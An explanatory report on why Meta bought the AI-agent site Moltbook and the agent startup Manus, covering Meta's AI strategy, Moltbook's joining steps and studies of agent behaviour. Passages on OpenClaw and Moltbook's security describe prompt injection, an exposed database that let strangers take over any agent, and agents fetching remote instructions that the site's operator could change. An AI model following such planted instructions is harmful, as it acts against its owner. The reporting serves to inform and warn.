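# Why Meta bought Moltbook, and how the deal fits Meta's work on AI agents

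## Meta's new AI division and the purchase of Manus, June to December 2025

Moltbook is a discussion site where AI agents write the posts and humans watch. On 10 March 2026, when the site was six weeks old, Meta said it was acquiring Moltbook and hiring its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr. Meta is the American company behind Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. It also made deals with two AI agent startups. In December 2025 it agreed to buy Manus, which sells an AI agent, and later in March 2026 it made a hiring and licensing deal with Dreamer.

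All three deals came after Meta, unhappy with its own AI models, began to assemble a new AI division in June 2025. By the end of the year, it had committed more than $16 billion to two transactions alone: a large stake in one AI company and the purchase of Manus.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks through other programs and websites. It is built on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce text of its own. If someone asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent opens the airlines' sites, compares fares for the dates free in the person's calendar, fills in the booking form and asks for approval before paying.

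A chatbot and an agent may run on the same language model, but the software around it differs. An agent's software gives the model a list of permitted actions, such as opening a web page or running a piece of code. The model writes out one of those actions, the software performs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next action. This repeats until the task is complete or the model gets stuck. An early mistake carries through to every later step, so an agent needs a more reliable model than a chatbot does. It also needs permission to act in the user's accounts and some knowledge of who the user is, which no model supplies.

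### Why an advertising company might want agents

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $200.97 billion for 2025, of which $196.18 billion, or 97.6%, came from advertising. Its apps earned another $2.6 billion from other sources, including the fees businesses pay to message customers on WhatsApp. Reality Labs, the unit that makes headsets and smart glasses, took in $2.2 billion and lost $19.2 billion. The advertising business depends on the size of the apps' audience, and on an average day in December 2025, 3.58 billion people used at least one of them.

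Meta reaches most of that audience through phones whose operating systems belong to Apple and Google. The risks Meta lists with its results include its dependence on "mobile operating systems, networks, and standards that we do not control". An assistant that comes with the phone can work across everything on it, but Meta has to gain that access one app at a time.

Meta also has no large cloud business renting computing power to other companies. The technology writer M.G. Siegler argued in *Manus* (2025), published the day after the deal was announced, that Microsoft, Google and Amazon earned money from AI both by selling more cloud services and by selling AI products directly to customers, while Meta did neither. AI earned Meta money only by improving its advertising, which the other three could do too. That indirect return was still large. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference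 Call* (2026), held on 28 January, the finance chief Susan Li put the revenue run rate of the company's video-generation tools for advertisers at $10 billion. But Meta's capital spending had reached $72 billion in 2025, and Li expected between $115 billion and $135 billion in 2026. Siegler argued that investors would accept such spending more easily if Meta had something to sell besides ads.

Agents offered a way into both kinds of business that Meta lacked. Companies already pay subscriptions for agents that do office work. A consumer agent in WhatsApp or Instagram could become the place where people start a purchase or plan a trip, regardless of who made their phone. One can also infer a defensive motive, since a shopper who lets another company's agent search for products does not see Meta's ads while browsing.

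On the January call, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, argued that much of an agent's value comes from "the unique context that they can see", and that Meta already holds a great deal of context about people's history, interests, content and relationships. He also promised "agentic shopping tools", which would help people find the right products from the businesses in Meta's catalogue, whereas Meta's ads help businesses find likely customers. Asked about income beyond ads, he said that ads would remain by far the most important driver of growth for the next couple of years, and that even a fast-growing new line would take time to become significant beside them.

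### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Before 2025, Meta's standing in AI rested largely on Llama, a family of language models that it let others download and modify, mostly free of charge. Fortune (2025) reported that the Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, fell short of expectations and that critics accused Meta of publishing misleading test scores for them. Meta repeatedly delayed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. It also had no "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba all had one.

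Zuckerberg responded by bringing in new leadership. In June 2025 Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that labels the data from which AI models learn, and recruited its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Meta paid $14.3 billion, according to O'Brien's *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (2025), which Axios rounds to $15 billion in *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Axios also reports that the stake carried no voting rights and valued Scale at more than $29 billion.

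Meta's investment was odd because it paid that much for just under half of a company and got no vote in it. *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (The Decoder, 2025) repeats CNBC's explanation that Meta wanted to avoid the regulatory risk of a full acquisition. At the time, a federal judge was deciding an antitrust case that the US Federal Trade Commission had brought against Meta. SiliconANGLE (2025) later described the transaction as "effectively an 'acquihire'" for Wang's services, meaning a deal made mainly to hire a company's staff, whether or not the buyer also takes over the company. Meta hired Scale's chief executive and several other employees, and Scale carried on under a new head.

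The practice has a long history at Meta. Oppong (2011), in *Startups Acquired By Facebook In 2010*, called most of Facebook's acquisitions up to then "talent acquisitions" and noted that the company often shut down the acquired products. The article quotes Zuckerberg as saying, "We have not once bought a company for the company," and explaining that the purpose was to get excellent people. SiliconFilter's *Mark Zuckerberg* covered an interview in which he made the same argument at Startup School, an event run by the startup investor Y Combinator.

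The 2010 remark is a poor guide to Facebook's later purchases. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, kept both running, and now earns much of its money from them. So the remark can't establish whether Meta is making a small purchase mainly to hire the staff or as a bet on the product.

On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg announced in a memo to staff a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), made up of the Llama teams, the AI product teams, the company's long-standing research lab and a new group that would develop the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer and head of MSL. Nat Friedman, who had run the code-hosting site GitHub, joined to lead it with him and took charge of products and applied research. In the memo, which Fortune printed in full, Zuckerberg named eleven other recruits, nearly all of them from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to OpenAI's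 chief executive, Sam Altman, Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Meta had also tried and failed to buy whole companies. Those that turned it down included Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, and the AI search company Perplexity.

Zuckerberg set the goal of "personal superintelligence for everyone". Superintelligence usually means AI that outdoes humans at most mental work. Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, observed that rival laboratories talked of scientific and economic breakthroughs, while Zuckerberg described an AI that helps an individual reach their goals and be a better friend. This description is close to that of a personal agent, though Zuckerberg did not yet call it one.

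In August Wang divided MSL into four groups. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* lists them from Wang's leaked memo:

- TBD Lab, a small team under Wang, trains the largest models. The initials stand for "to be determined".
- FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), Meta's older research lab, does longer-term work.
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, puts the models into things that people use.
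- MSL Infrastructure runs the data centres and chips.

The organisation was unsettled. Huang, in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*, counted three earlier reshuffles. In October Meta cut 600 jobs in the division, and in November Yann LeCun, the best-known scientist at FAIR, left to start a company.

Analysts disagreed about what the division was for. Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum Group told Goldman that the Llama models had "seemingly stalled", and that Meta's prospects depended less on research than on using AI to bring people back to its apps each day. Mike Proulx of Forrester thought Meta was set on building the most powerful models. He also noted that Zuckerberg had named smart glasses, not the apps, as the main way superintelligence would enter people's lives. Meta had the budget to pursue both aims, but in the second half of 2025 it had no new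 model to show for either. In December it bought Manus, which already had a working agent.

### Manus

Manus comes from Butterfly Effect, a company that Xiao Hong founded in China in 2022. Its first success was Monica, a browser extension that gave people access to several companies' language models through one window. The company began work on an agent in October 2024 and opened Manus to invited users on 6 March 2025. A launch video in which the agent sorted résumés and analysed stocks drew more than a million views within twenty hours, and resellers got over $1,000 for an invitation code. In April the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued the company at about $500 million. Soon afterwards Butterfly Effect moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off most of its staff in China.

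Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta is dropping over $2 billion for an AI startup*, lists résumé screening, trip planning and the analysis of share portfolios as typical jobs for Manus. To screen résumés, a user describes the vacancy in ordinary language and attaches the applications. Manus then starts a virtual computer, a simulated machine in a data centre with its own browser, files and programs. On this machine, the agent opens each application in turn, notes the candidate's experience, compares it with the requirements, looks up missing information and puts the results into a ranked table. The user receives the finished document without having to direct the steps in between.

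Work of this kind uses a lot of computing. When Manus announced the sale, it said its agent had processed more than 147 trillion tokens and created over 80 million virtual computers in a few months. Language models process text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. Manus's figures work out to a rough average of about 1.8 million tokens per virtual computer, while a chatbot's reply commonly takes a few hundred or a few thousand.

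Manus did this processing with several models from other companies, including Anthropic and Alibaba, as Siegler noted. Butterfly Effect had built the surrounding software, which starts the machines, passes instructions and results back and forth, and keeps a long task on course. The company called this software an "execution layer". Using outside models let a startup of about 100 people offer a capable agent without the expense of training a model. It also left the product dependent on suppliers who sold their own agents, and Siegler doubted whether those suppliers would be as willing to serve Manus once it belonged to Meta.

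Manus had paying customers, and in December 2025 it put its revenue run rate at $125 million. That was up nearly 40% from about $90 million in August, which is fast growth for any business. A run rate scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year, so Manus had not earned $125 million in any twelve months. About $100 million of the figure was annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the subscriptions then in force. At a run rate of $125 million, Manus would have added only 0.06% to Meta's revenue.

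Meta announced the purchase on 29 December without disclosing the price. Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025) put it at more than $2 billion, citing people familiar with the matter, who also said that the two sides had agreed in about ten days. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the same figure and said that Manus had been looking for new investors at a valuation of $2 billion when Meta approached. A source told *Nikkei Asia* that the price was between $2 billion and $3 billion. Even $2 billion is sixteen times the December run rate and four times the valuation implied by Benchmark's investment eight months earlier.

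eeNews Europe counted this as Meta's fifth AI-related acquisition of the year. The company's accounts show the same burst of buying. Meta spent $4.2 billion on acquiring businesses and intangible assets in 2025, against $270 million in 2024, and the Scale stake is too large to be part of that sum.

Meta promised to keep selling the Manus service and to build the technology into its own products, including Meta AI, the assistant inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It said in its announcement that Manus was "already serving the daily needs of millions of users and businesses worldwide" (Fortune, 2025). Meta published the announcement on a page for business customers, under a title about speeding up AI innovation for businesses, but it also wrote of bringing a leading agent "to billions of people".

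Manus told its customers that subscriptions would continue through its own app and website, and that the company would stay in Singapore. Xiao said that joining Meta would not alter "how Manus works or how decisions are made". A Meta spokesperson told *Nikkei Asia* that no Chinese ownership would remain after the deal and that Manus would end its operations in China. The Chinese government still ordered the purchase undone in April 2026.

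The *Journal* reported that Xiao would answer to Javier Olivan, the chief operating officer, and not to Wang, which is perhaps the best clue to Meta's intentions. Siegler took this to mean that Meta was creating a new line of business. He contrasted the deal with the Scale investment, in which Meta paid seven times as much for less than half the company. The promise to keep the subscriptions going fits that reading, since a 2010-style acqui-hire would more likely have closed the product and moved the engineers. Still, the staff were also valuable to Meta, which had spent the summer bidding for researchers one at a time, and Wang publicly welcomed the deal. Siegler also expected the technology to help Meta's consumer products.

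### What Meta had and lacked as 2026 began

A month later, the integration of Manus was still a plan. Neither Zuckerberg nor Li mentioned Manus in their opening remarks on the January call, and Zuckerberg brought it up only when an analyst asked where the long-term revenue would come from. He said many businesses already paid for Manus to improve their results, and Meta meant to integrate "that kind of thing into our ads and business manager", the tools companies use to run their advertising and accounts on Meta's platforms. He did not mention a Manus agent for ordinary users in his answer.

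Meta did have some simpler agents of its own in use. Its "Business AIs", which answer customers' questions for shops, held more than a million conversations a week on Meta's messaging apps in Mexico and the Philippines. Li wanted them to go beyond questions about product availability and "help people get things done right within WhatsApp". In the last quarter of 2025, Meta also began testing an assistant that helps advertisers adjust their campaigns and resolve account problems.

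The most serious gap was the model. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta had "rebuilt the foundations" of its AI work in 2025 and would begin shipping new models over the coming months. He expected the first to be good, but to matter mainly as evidence of how quickly the division was improving. When pressed for details, he twice apologised for giving unfulfilling answers. MSL did not release its first model, Muse Spark, until April 2026, and until then the best agent Meta owned ran on competitors' models. Computing power was also short. Li said that demand within the company had grown faster than supply, and that the shortage would probably last through much of 2026.

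Meta also had no personal agent for the people who use its apps. By then, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon had each launched at least one agent service for consumers. Meta had the audience and the personal data that Zuckerberg thought would make such an agent useful, and the purchase of Manus brought in engineers who knew how to build one.

In their prepared remarks, Zuckerberg and Li described only agents that dealt with people or businesses. Neither discussed what agents belonging to different people might do with one another, or how one agent could find another and identify its owner. Within days of the call, thousands of agents were posting to each other on Moltbook.

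## Moltbook from its launch to its sale, January to March 2026

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026, the same day as Meta's call with investors. According to Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, its creator, the AI entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, wanted his agent to do more than answer emails. He and the agent built a site where agents could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind". Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit. Agents start threads on topic boards called "submolts", comment on each other's posts and vote on them.

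### OpenClaw and the steps for joining

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program by the software developer Peter Steinberger. It connects a language model to the user's computer, creating an agent that can work with files and take orders through messaging apps such as Signal and Discord. Steinberger first named it Clawdbot, but dropped the name after Anthropic objected that it sounded like Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Moltbook was named after Moltbot, the program's next name, which lasted only a few days.

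When Moltbook opened, OpenClaw was two months old and already had more than 114,000 stars on GitHub. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) illustrates OpenClaw's appeal with the example of an owner whose agent negotiated with several car dealers by email and bought a car.

Owners extend OpenClaw with "skills", packages of written instructions that the agent reads and carries out. Following instructions from outside sources also makes the program dangerous, because a language model can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from ones that a stranger has planted in a web page or message. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. Willison, a developer who first wrote about the risks of rogue digital assistants in 2023, had not dared to install OpenClaw himself.

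Moltbook used a skill to recruit its members. Joining took four steps:

1. The owner sends the agent a link to a file on Moltbook's site and tells it to follow the instructions there.
2. The agent saves the instructions and registers an account through Moltbook's API, the interface that lets programs use the site. Moltbook issues an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the agent in every later request, and a claim link.
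3. The agent passes the claim link to its owner, who posts a message on X to claim the agent. The example in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) begins "I'm claiming my AI agent".
4. The agent adds Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a list of jobs that OpenClaw goes through at regular intervals. On each visit the agent fetches fresh instructions from Moltbook and reads new posts. It can then post, comment, vote or start a submolt.

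Schlicht said that agents visited Moltbook about every 30 minutes, but the instructions that Willison copied on 30 January set a gap of at least four hours between visits. Schlicht may have been describing the heartbeat itself. At each heartbeat, the agent is instructed to check whether four hours have passed, which makes sense only if heartbeats come more often than that.

Because agents fetch new instructions on every visit, whoever runs Moltbook, including any future buyer, can change what all of them do there and perhaps on their owners' computers. Willison hoped that the site's owner would never abuse this power or lose control of the site.

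### What owner verification proves

The claim on X shows that whoever controls an X account has publicly accepted an agent as their own. Moltbook displays that account's name on the agent's profile, so other people can see whom to hold responsible. But an X account can be anonymous, and it may not last. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) reports that of 1,494 such accounts researchers looked up, 213 had disappeared or changed their names.

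The claim does not show who writes the posts. At first, Moltbook accepted any post with a valid API key, so a person could write a message and send it with the key in a single command. Reece Rogers, a reporter at *Wired*, got onto the site this way by copying the commands that agents use.

There are also many cases between a post written by a human and one written independently by an agent. An owner can tell an agent what to write about, or dictate the whole text. Owners also write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, which is why *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the typical member as closer to "a programmable persona than an independent actor". Even an unprompted post can therefore reflect the owner's wishes.

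### The size of the site and the open database

Moltbook's homepage showed 32,912 agents on 30 January and about 1.5 million within days. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, compared the larger figure with the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each.

That average probably doesn't describe a typical owner. Moltbook didn't limit how fast anyone could create accounts, and Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who examined the site, told Huamani that he had ordered his own agent to register a million. If the count included all of those, they made up two-thirds of Moltbook's advertised population, and the rest averaged about 30 per owner. Nagli almost certainly didn't post a million claims on X, so the number of registered agents is also weak evidence of how many had a verified owner.

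Far fewer than 1.5 million agents took part, though the number was still large for an experiment less than a week old. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* found that 20,894 agents, or about 1.4% of 1.5 million, had posted at least once by 2 February.

Wiz could inspect the database because Moltbook had left it open. The site kept its data with Supabase, a database hosting service, and the code that every visitor's browser downloads contained a Supabase key. Such a key is safe to publish if the site's developers have also set rules on which records it can open. Moltbook's developers had not, so anyone with the key could read and change everything. Wiz found:

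- the API keys of all 1.5 million agents, with which a stranger could post as any of them
- 35,000 email addresses, many of them from people who had signed up for a planned product for building apps for agents
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained passwords to other services, such as OpenAI API keys

Nagli also rewrote a live post to prove that he could. Because agents read the site automatically, an attacker with the same access could have hidden commands for them in a popular post, a technique called prompt injection.

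The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the flaw independently. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* made it public on 31 January. 404 Media's reporters confirmed that they could reach the keys, according to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*. Wiz reported the problem to Moltbook at 22:06 UTC that day. The first repair closed some of the tables, but Wiz kept finding other exposed tables and discovered that it could still edit posts. The last repair came at 01:00, just under three hours after the report. Moltbook also went offline for a time and cancelled every agent's API key, so owners had to reconnect their agents.

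Schlicht had written earlier on X, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook." He had described the design and let an AI write the program, a practice called vibe coding. Wiz considered the open database a typical result, because AI coding tools did not yet check access rules for the developer. If one person could produce the site this way, Meta's engineers could have built a safer copy in very little time, so the code alone would not have been worth much to Meta.

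### Who wrote the viral posts

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, plotted against humans and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI might surpass human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, was at first amazed by the site but later called it a "dumpster fire". Many posts were more practical. Willison liked one in which an agent explained how its owner had given it remote control of an Android phone, and linked to a guide for doing the same.

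AI agents could have written the strange posts without being conscious and without a person faking them. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, pointed out to Huamani that language models learn from both Reddit threads and science fiction about AI. An agent told to post on a Reddit-like site will readily combine the two.

But people had reasons to invent such posts. A cryptocurrency called MOLT, launched alongside the site, rose more than 1,800% within a day, and agents that attracted attention could advertise their owners' products. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, investigated several of the most widely shared screenshots. He traced some to accounts used for marketing and found that others showed posts that had never appeared on Moltbook.

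Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person intervenes at odd moments. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. A result of zero means perfectly regular posting. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced:

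| Result | Li's classification | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made headlines, and found that none of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. The earliest posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts that posted at irregular intervals. The habit of writing about "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

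The method probably misses many autonomous agents, because Moltbook's instructions let an agent decide on each visit whether to post. If an agent visits exactly on schedule but posts on a random half of its visits, the gaps between its posts give a result of about 0.7, which puts it in the unclear group. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to fall below 0.5.

Li also checked the classification against activity after the site came back online, when owners had to reconnect their agents, but gives conflicting accounts of the result. One passage says irregular accounts returned first and made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours. Another says the regular agents resumed before people got involved again. The percentages are therefore rough, though the history of the viral themes agrees with what Stewart found by a different method.

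Some of the manipulation was much easier to detect. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments on the site, nearly all of them on 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments typically arrived 12 seconds apart.

In February Moltbook added a test to keep humans out. To publish a post, an agent has to solve an arithmetic problem about lobsters, written in scrambled text, within a short time. A language model can decode the text faster than a person usually can. But a person can write a post and have a script get the answer from a language model and submit it in time, so passing the test proves only that the sender has access to a language model.

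### Whether the agents interacted

Whether Moltbook's agents responded to each other also mattered to a company interested in how agents might interact. Several research groups studied this using public records of the site's first weeks. They agreed that conversations were short, but disagreed about whether agents changed their behaviour in response to others.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the site's first three and a half days, when 6,159 active agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Almost 95% of posts received a comment, the first typically within 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments got no reply. When one agent had replied to another, the second had ever replied to the first in only about 20% of cases, compared with 30% to 70% on some human social networks. About a third of all messages were exact copies of other messages, and seven texts made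 up 16% of the total. Holtz concluded that the activity might be an imitation of social life, or a form of it unlike the human one.

In a larger study, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked through 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the launch to 8 February for signs that agents influenced each other. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so they could calculate how similar any two posts were.

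To test whether agents learn from votes, the researchers divided each agent's posts into successive groups of ten and picked out the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring posts in each group. If agents learned from votes, their next ten posts should be closer in meaning to the top three and further from the bottom three. On average, they were neither. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random among the posts and repeated the calculation, the results looked almost the same, so the real votes had no more effect than randomly assigned ones.

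A second test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no more similar than the earlier ones to the post the agent had commented on. Li and colleagues described this as interaction without influence.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. The study followed 148,335 agents until 28 February and found that they "respond strongly to social rewards". The researchers compared each agent's posts before and after its most upvoted one. The most popular agents wrote about 60% of their posts after that point. Among 9,214 agents with a written self-description, 71% wrote posts that matched it less closely afterwards, and the average similarity between their posts and the description fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

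These results are weaker evidence of influence than they seem. If an agent's best post came at a random point in its history, about half of its posts would come after it, and for less popular agents the share fell to around 35%. Feng and colleagues also found that agents drift away from their self-descriptions over time in general, though by less in their first week. Li and colleagues used shuffled scores as a check, but Feng and colleagues describe no similar comparison with a randomly chosen post, which would show how much of the later change had to do with the upvotes.

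The findings don't fully contradict each other, since an agent could post more after a success without writing more of the kind of post that succeeded. Feng and colleagues also have better evidence that agents noticed what was happening around them. On 9 February, a scheme for creating digital tokens flooded the site with 356,389 near-identical posts, 96% of that day's total. In submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency, the researchers found 886 posts discussing the flood, 305 of them complaints.

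The flood of spam probably also explains part of the large difference between the two studies' figures. Feng and colleagues report that 66% of posts received no comments, compared with about 5% in Holtz's study of the first days. They found that 2.9% of agents replied to each other, while Holtz found 20%. Both figures suggest little back-and-forth, but it's unclear how much of the decline came from spam and how much from a change in the agents' behaviour.

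None of these studies could tell agents from people posing as agents. Holtz acknowledged this, but Li and colleagues assumed that no humans took part, which Wiz had already disproved. The studies' conclusions therefore apply to Moltbook accounts, whether agents or people operated them.

Moltbook's members rarely used its large list of agents to seek out a particular one, although Meta later described the site as a directory of agents. In another experiment, Li and colleagues published 45 posts on the site asking for recommendations of influential members or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received recommendations that led to real accounts or posts. Ning Li found that 86% of first contacts between agents happened when one came across the other's new post, and less than 1% through a direct mention.

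### What the industry thought before the sale

Some prominent people in AI were more impressed by OpenClaw than by Moltbook. At a conference in early February, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that Moltbook might be a passing fad but that OpenClaw was not. He valued agents that can use a computer on their owner's behalf, and posting on a discussion site was only one thing such agents could do.

Later that month, Steinberger, who created the OpenClaw software behind most of Moltbook's agents, joined OpenAI, one of Meta's main rivals. OpenAI did not gain exclusive control of OpenClaw, because it is open source and anyone may copy and run it. A company that wanted people associated with the OpenClaw boom could still hire the team behind Moltbook.

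Answering questions on Instagram in February, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that he didn't find Moltbook "particularly interesting", though the idea of humans sneaking in and pretending to be bots amused him. His opinion may not have reflected Meta's as a whole, because Alexandr Wang, not Bosworth, ran Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that Schlicht and Parr would join in March.

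## The deal of 10 March 2026 and the reasons Meta gave

Axios first reported the Moltbook deal on Tuesday 10 March 2026, and Meta confirmed it within hours. Meta had said that it "has agreed to acquire" the site by 14:50 UTC, when Bloomberg published *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The two sides had only an agreement at that point, though many headlines announced a completed purchase. Meta told Axios that it expected to close the deal in mid-March and that the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, would start at Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) on 16 March. Slashdot's *Meta Acquires Moltbook, the Social Network For AI Agents* reprints these details from the Axios report.

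Meta did not disclose the price. People familiar with its purchase of Manus gave reporters a figure for that deal, but Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026), an Associated Press report, includes none for Moltbook.

Moltbook had grown since February, at least by its own count. Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’* gives the site's figure at the time of the sale as 2.8 million agents, and SiliconANGLE's *Meta Platforms buys Moltbook, the bizarre and fascinating social network* (2026) reports nearly 19,000 submolts, the site's topic boards. Meta bought the site and hired the people who ran it, but the agents with accounts there did not belong to Moltbook. Most of them ran on their owners' computers, using the open-source program OpenClaw and language models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

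### The founders

Before Moltbook, Schlicht and Parr worked together at Octane AI, an e-commerce company that Parr co-founded, according to Sherwood News. Schlicht was its chief executive and Parr its president. Schlicht has said that he made Moltbook in one weekend. The agent he used was called Clawd Clawderberg, a play on Mark Zuckerberg's name, and Engadget's *Meta is buying Moltbook, the ridiculous social network populated by AI bots* described a job at Meta as a fitting end to the joke.

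The founders' experience in shopping matched Meta's plan for "agentic shopping tools", which Zuckerberg had promised investors in January. But Meta bought Moltbook, not the founders' earlier business, Octane AI, and it did not mention Octane AI or shopping when it explained the deal. Any link between that business and Meta's shopping plans is therefore an inference.

The founders were joining a division in some disorder. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* refers to reports from earlier in March that Meta had begun to reorganise MSL again, moving some engineering teams and some responsibility for its models. Alexandr Wang, the head of MSL, had reportedly clashed over the direction of Meta's AI work with other senior executives, including Andrew Bosworth, the technology chief who had found Moltbook uninteresting a month before. Meta said the founders would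 join MSL but did not name a team or project.

### Meta's public statement

Meta gave its reasons in a two-sentence statement that a spokesperson sent to reporters. In the first sentence, Meta said the Moltbook team's arrival "opens up new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". Meta credited the team with this, and could pursue these new ways with Schlicht and Parr on staff even if it closed the site.

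"People and businesses" covers both groups that Meta had been building agents for. Meta did not say which group the Moltbook team would serve, whether the agents would be Meta's own or other companies', or whether they would interact with one another. OpenAI had been a little more specific in February, when it hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw. Sam Altman said Steinberger would work on personal agents that interact with each other "to do very useful things for people".

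In its second sentence, Meta gives its only description of what Moltbook does, praising the team's "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory" as a "novel step in a rapidly developing space". This is an unusual way to describe a discussion site. Moltbook introduced itself to agents as "the social network for AI agents", and the press wrote mostly about the strange conversations there. Meta, which runs the largest social networks in the world, mentioned the directory of members but not the conversations.

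That choice is the best evidence in the statement of what interested Meta, but the statement was written for the press, and Meta had good reason to talk about something other than the fake posts Moltbook was famous for. Meta also praised an approach, which its engineers could rebuild from scratch, and did not promise to keep the existing directory or open a new one.

At the end of the statement, Meta says it looks forward to bringing "innovative, secure agentic experiences to everyone". "Agentic experiences" is an industry term for products or features in which an agent does the work. "Everyone" suggests Meta's billions of ordinary users, whereas Moltbook had attracted people willing to install experimental software. However, Meta made no commitment and named no product.

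The word "secure" was questionable for Moltbook, whose open database had let strangers take over any agent on the site. Moltbook had fixed that flaw, but its basic design still let whoever ran the site change the instructions that agents fetch and follow, a risk that had worried Willison. ClawHub's *Moltbook*, a page on a site that distributes skills for OpenClaw, contains a copy of those instructions and the results of an automated security check. The check labelled the skill "suspicious" with medium confidence, mainly because of the same risk. It also flagged Moltbook's recommendation to save the agent's API key in an unencrypted file.

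Closing the database did not stop agents from repeatedly fetching instructions from a remote server. This fetching also brings agents back to the site every few hours, so Meta could not simply remove it. To offer a secure version, Meta would need another way to keep agents in contact that doesn't require owners to let their agents take instructions from a remote server. Other companies were also spending money on agent security. In the same week, OpenAI said it was buying Promptfoo, which tests agents for risky behaviour.

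### The internal post

Axios also saw an internal post by Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, that gives a more specific reason for the deal than the public statement. Shah wrote that the Moltbook team "has given agents a way to verify their identity" and to connect with one another on behalf of their humans. The result, according to the post, is a registry of verified agents that are "tethered to human owners". He also credited the team with new ways for agents to share content and "coordinate complex tasks".

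Several outlets carried these passages, including The Decoder in *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*, but they all took the words from Axios and so don't independently confirm them. Only Axios reported having seen the post. It is probably genuine, because the quotations are long and specific and agree with the public statement, which uses "directory" to mean much the same thing as Shah's "registry".

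The public statement does not mention human owners or verified identity, so the argument that Meta wanted Moltbook for its method of tying agents to people depends on Shah's post.

Shah also made the registry sound more complete than it was. Tom's Guide reports that owners had verified just under 200,000 agents on X, about one in fourteen of the 2.8 million that Moltbook claimed at the time of the sale. The rest had no public link to any human. Few agents were coordinating complex tasks, either. Studies of the site's first weeks had found mostly short exchanges. Shah may have been describing what the design made possible, which is a reasonable thing to value in a six-week-old site.

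### What an agent directory has to do

An agent directory is a register in which agents can find and contact each other. Suppose that someone's agent needs to book a plumber, and that local plumbers have agents that take bookings. The first agent could search the web and fill in a form on each plumber's site. With a directory, it could look up the plumbers' agents, ask several of them for a price and a time, and settle the booking with one. For that to work, the directory has to do four things:

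- give each agent a stable identity, so that customers can recognise the agent they dealt with last month and an impostor can't take its place
- link the agent to an owner, who is answerable if it takes a deposit and no plumber comes
- list what the agent can do, so that a search for emergency plumbing finds the right ones
- let other agents reach it at any hour and get an answer in time to be useful

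Moltbook had parts of all four. The copy of its instructions on ClawHub is early, and Moltbook may have changed some details by March, but it shows the basics of how the site worked.

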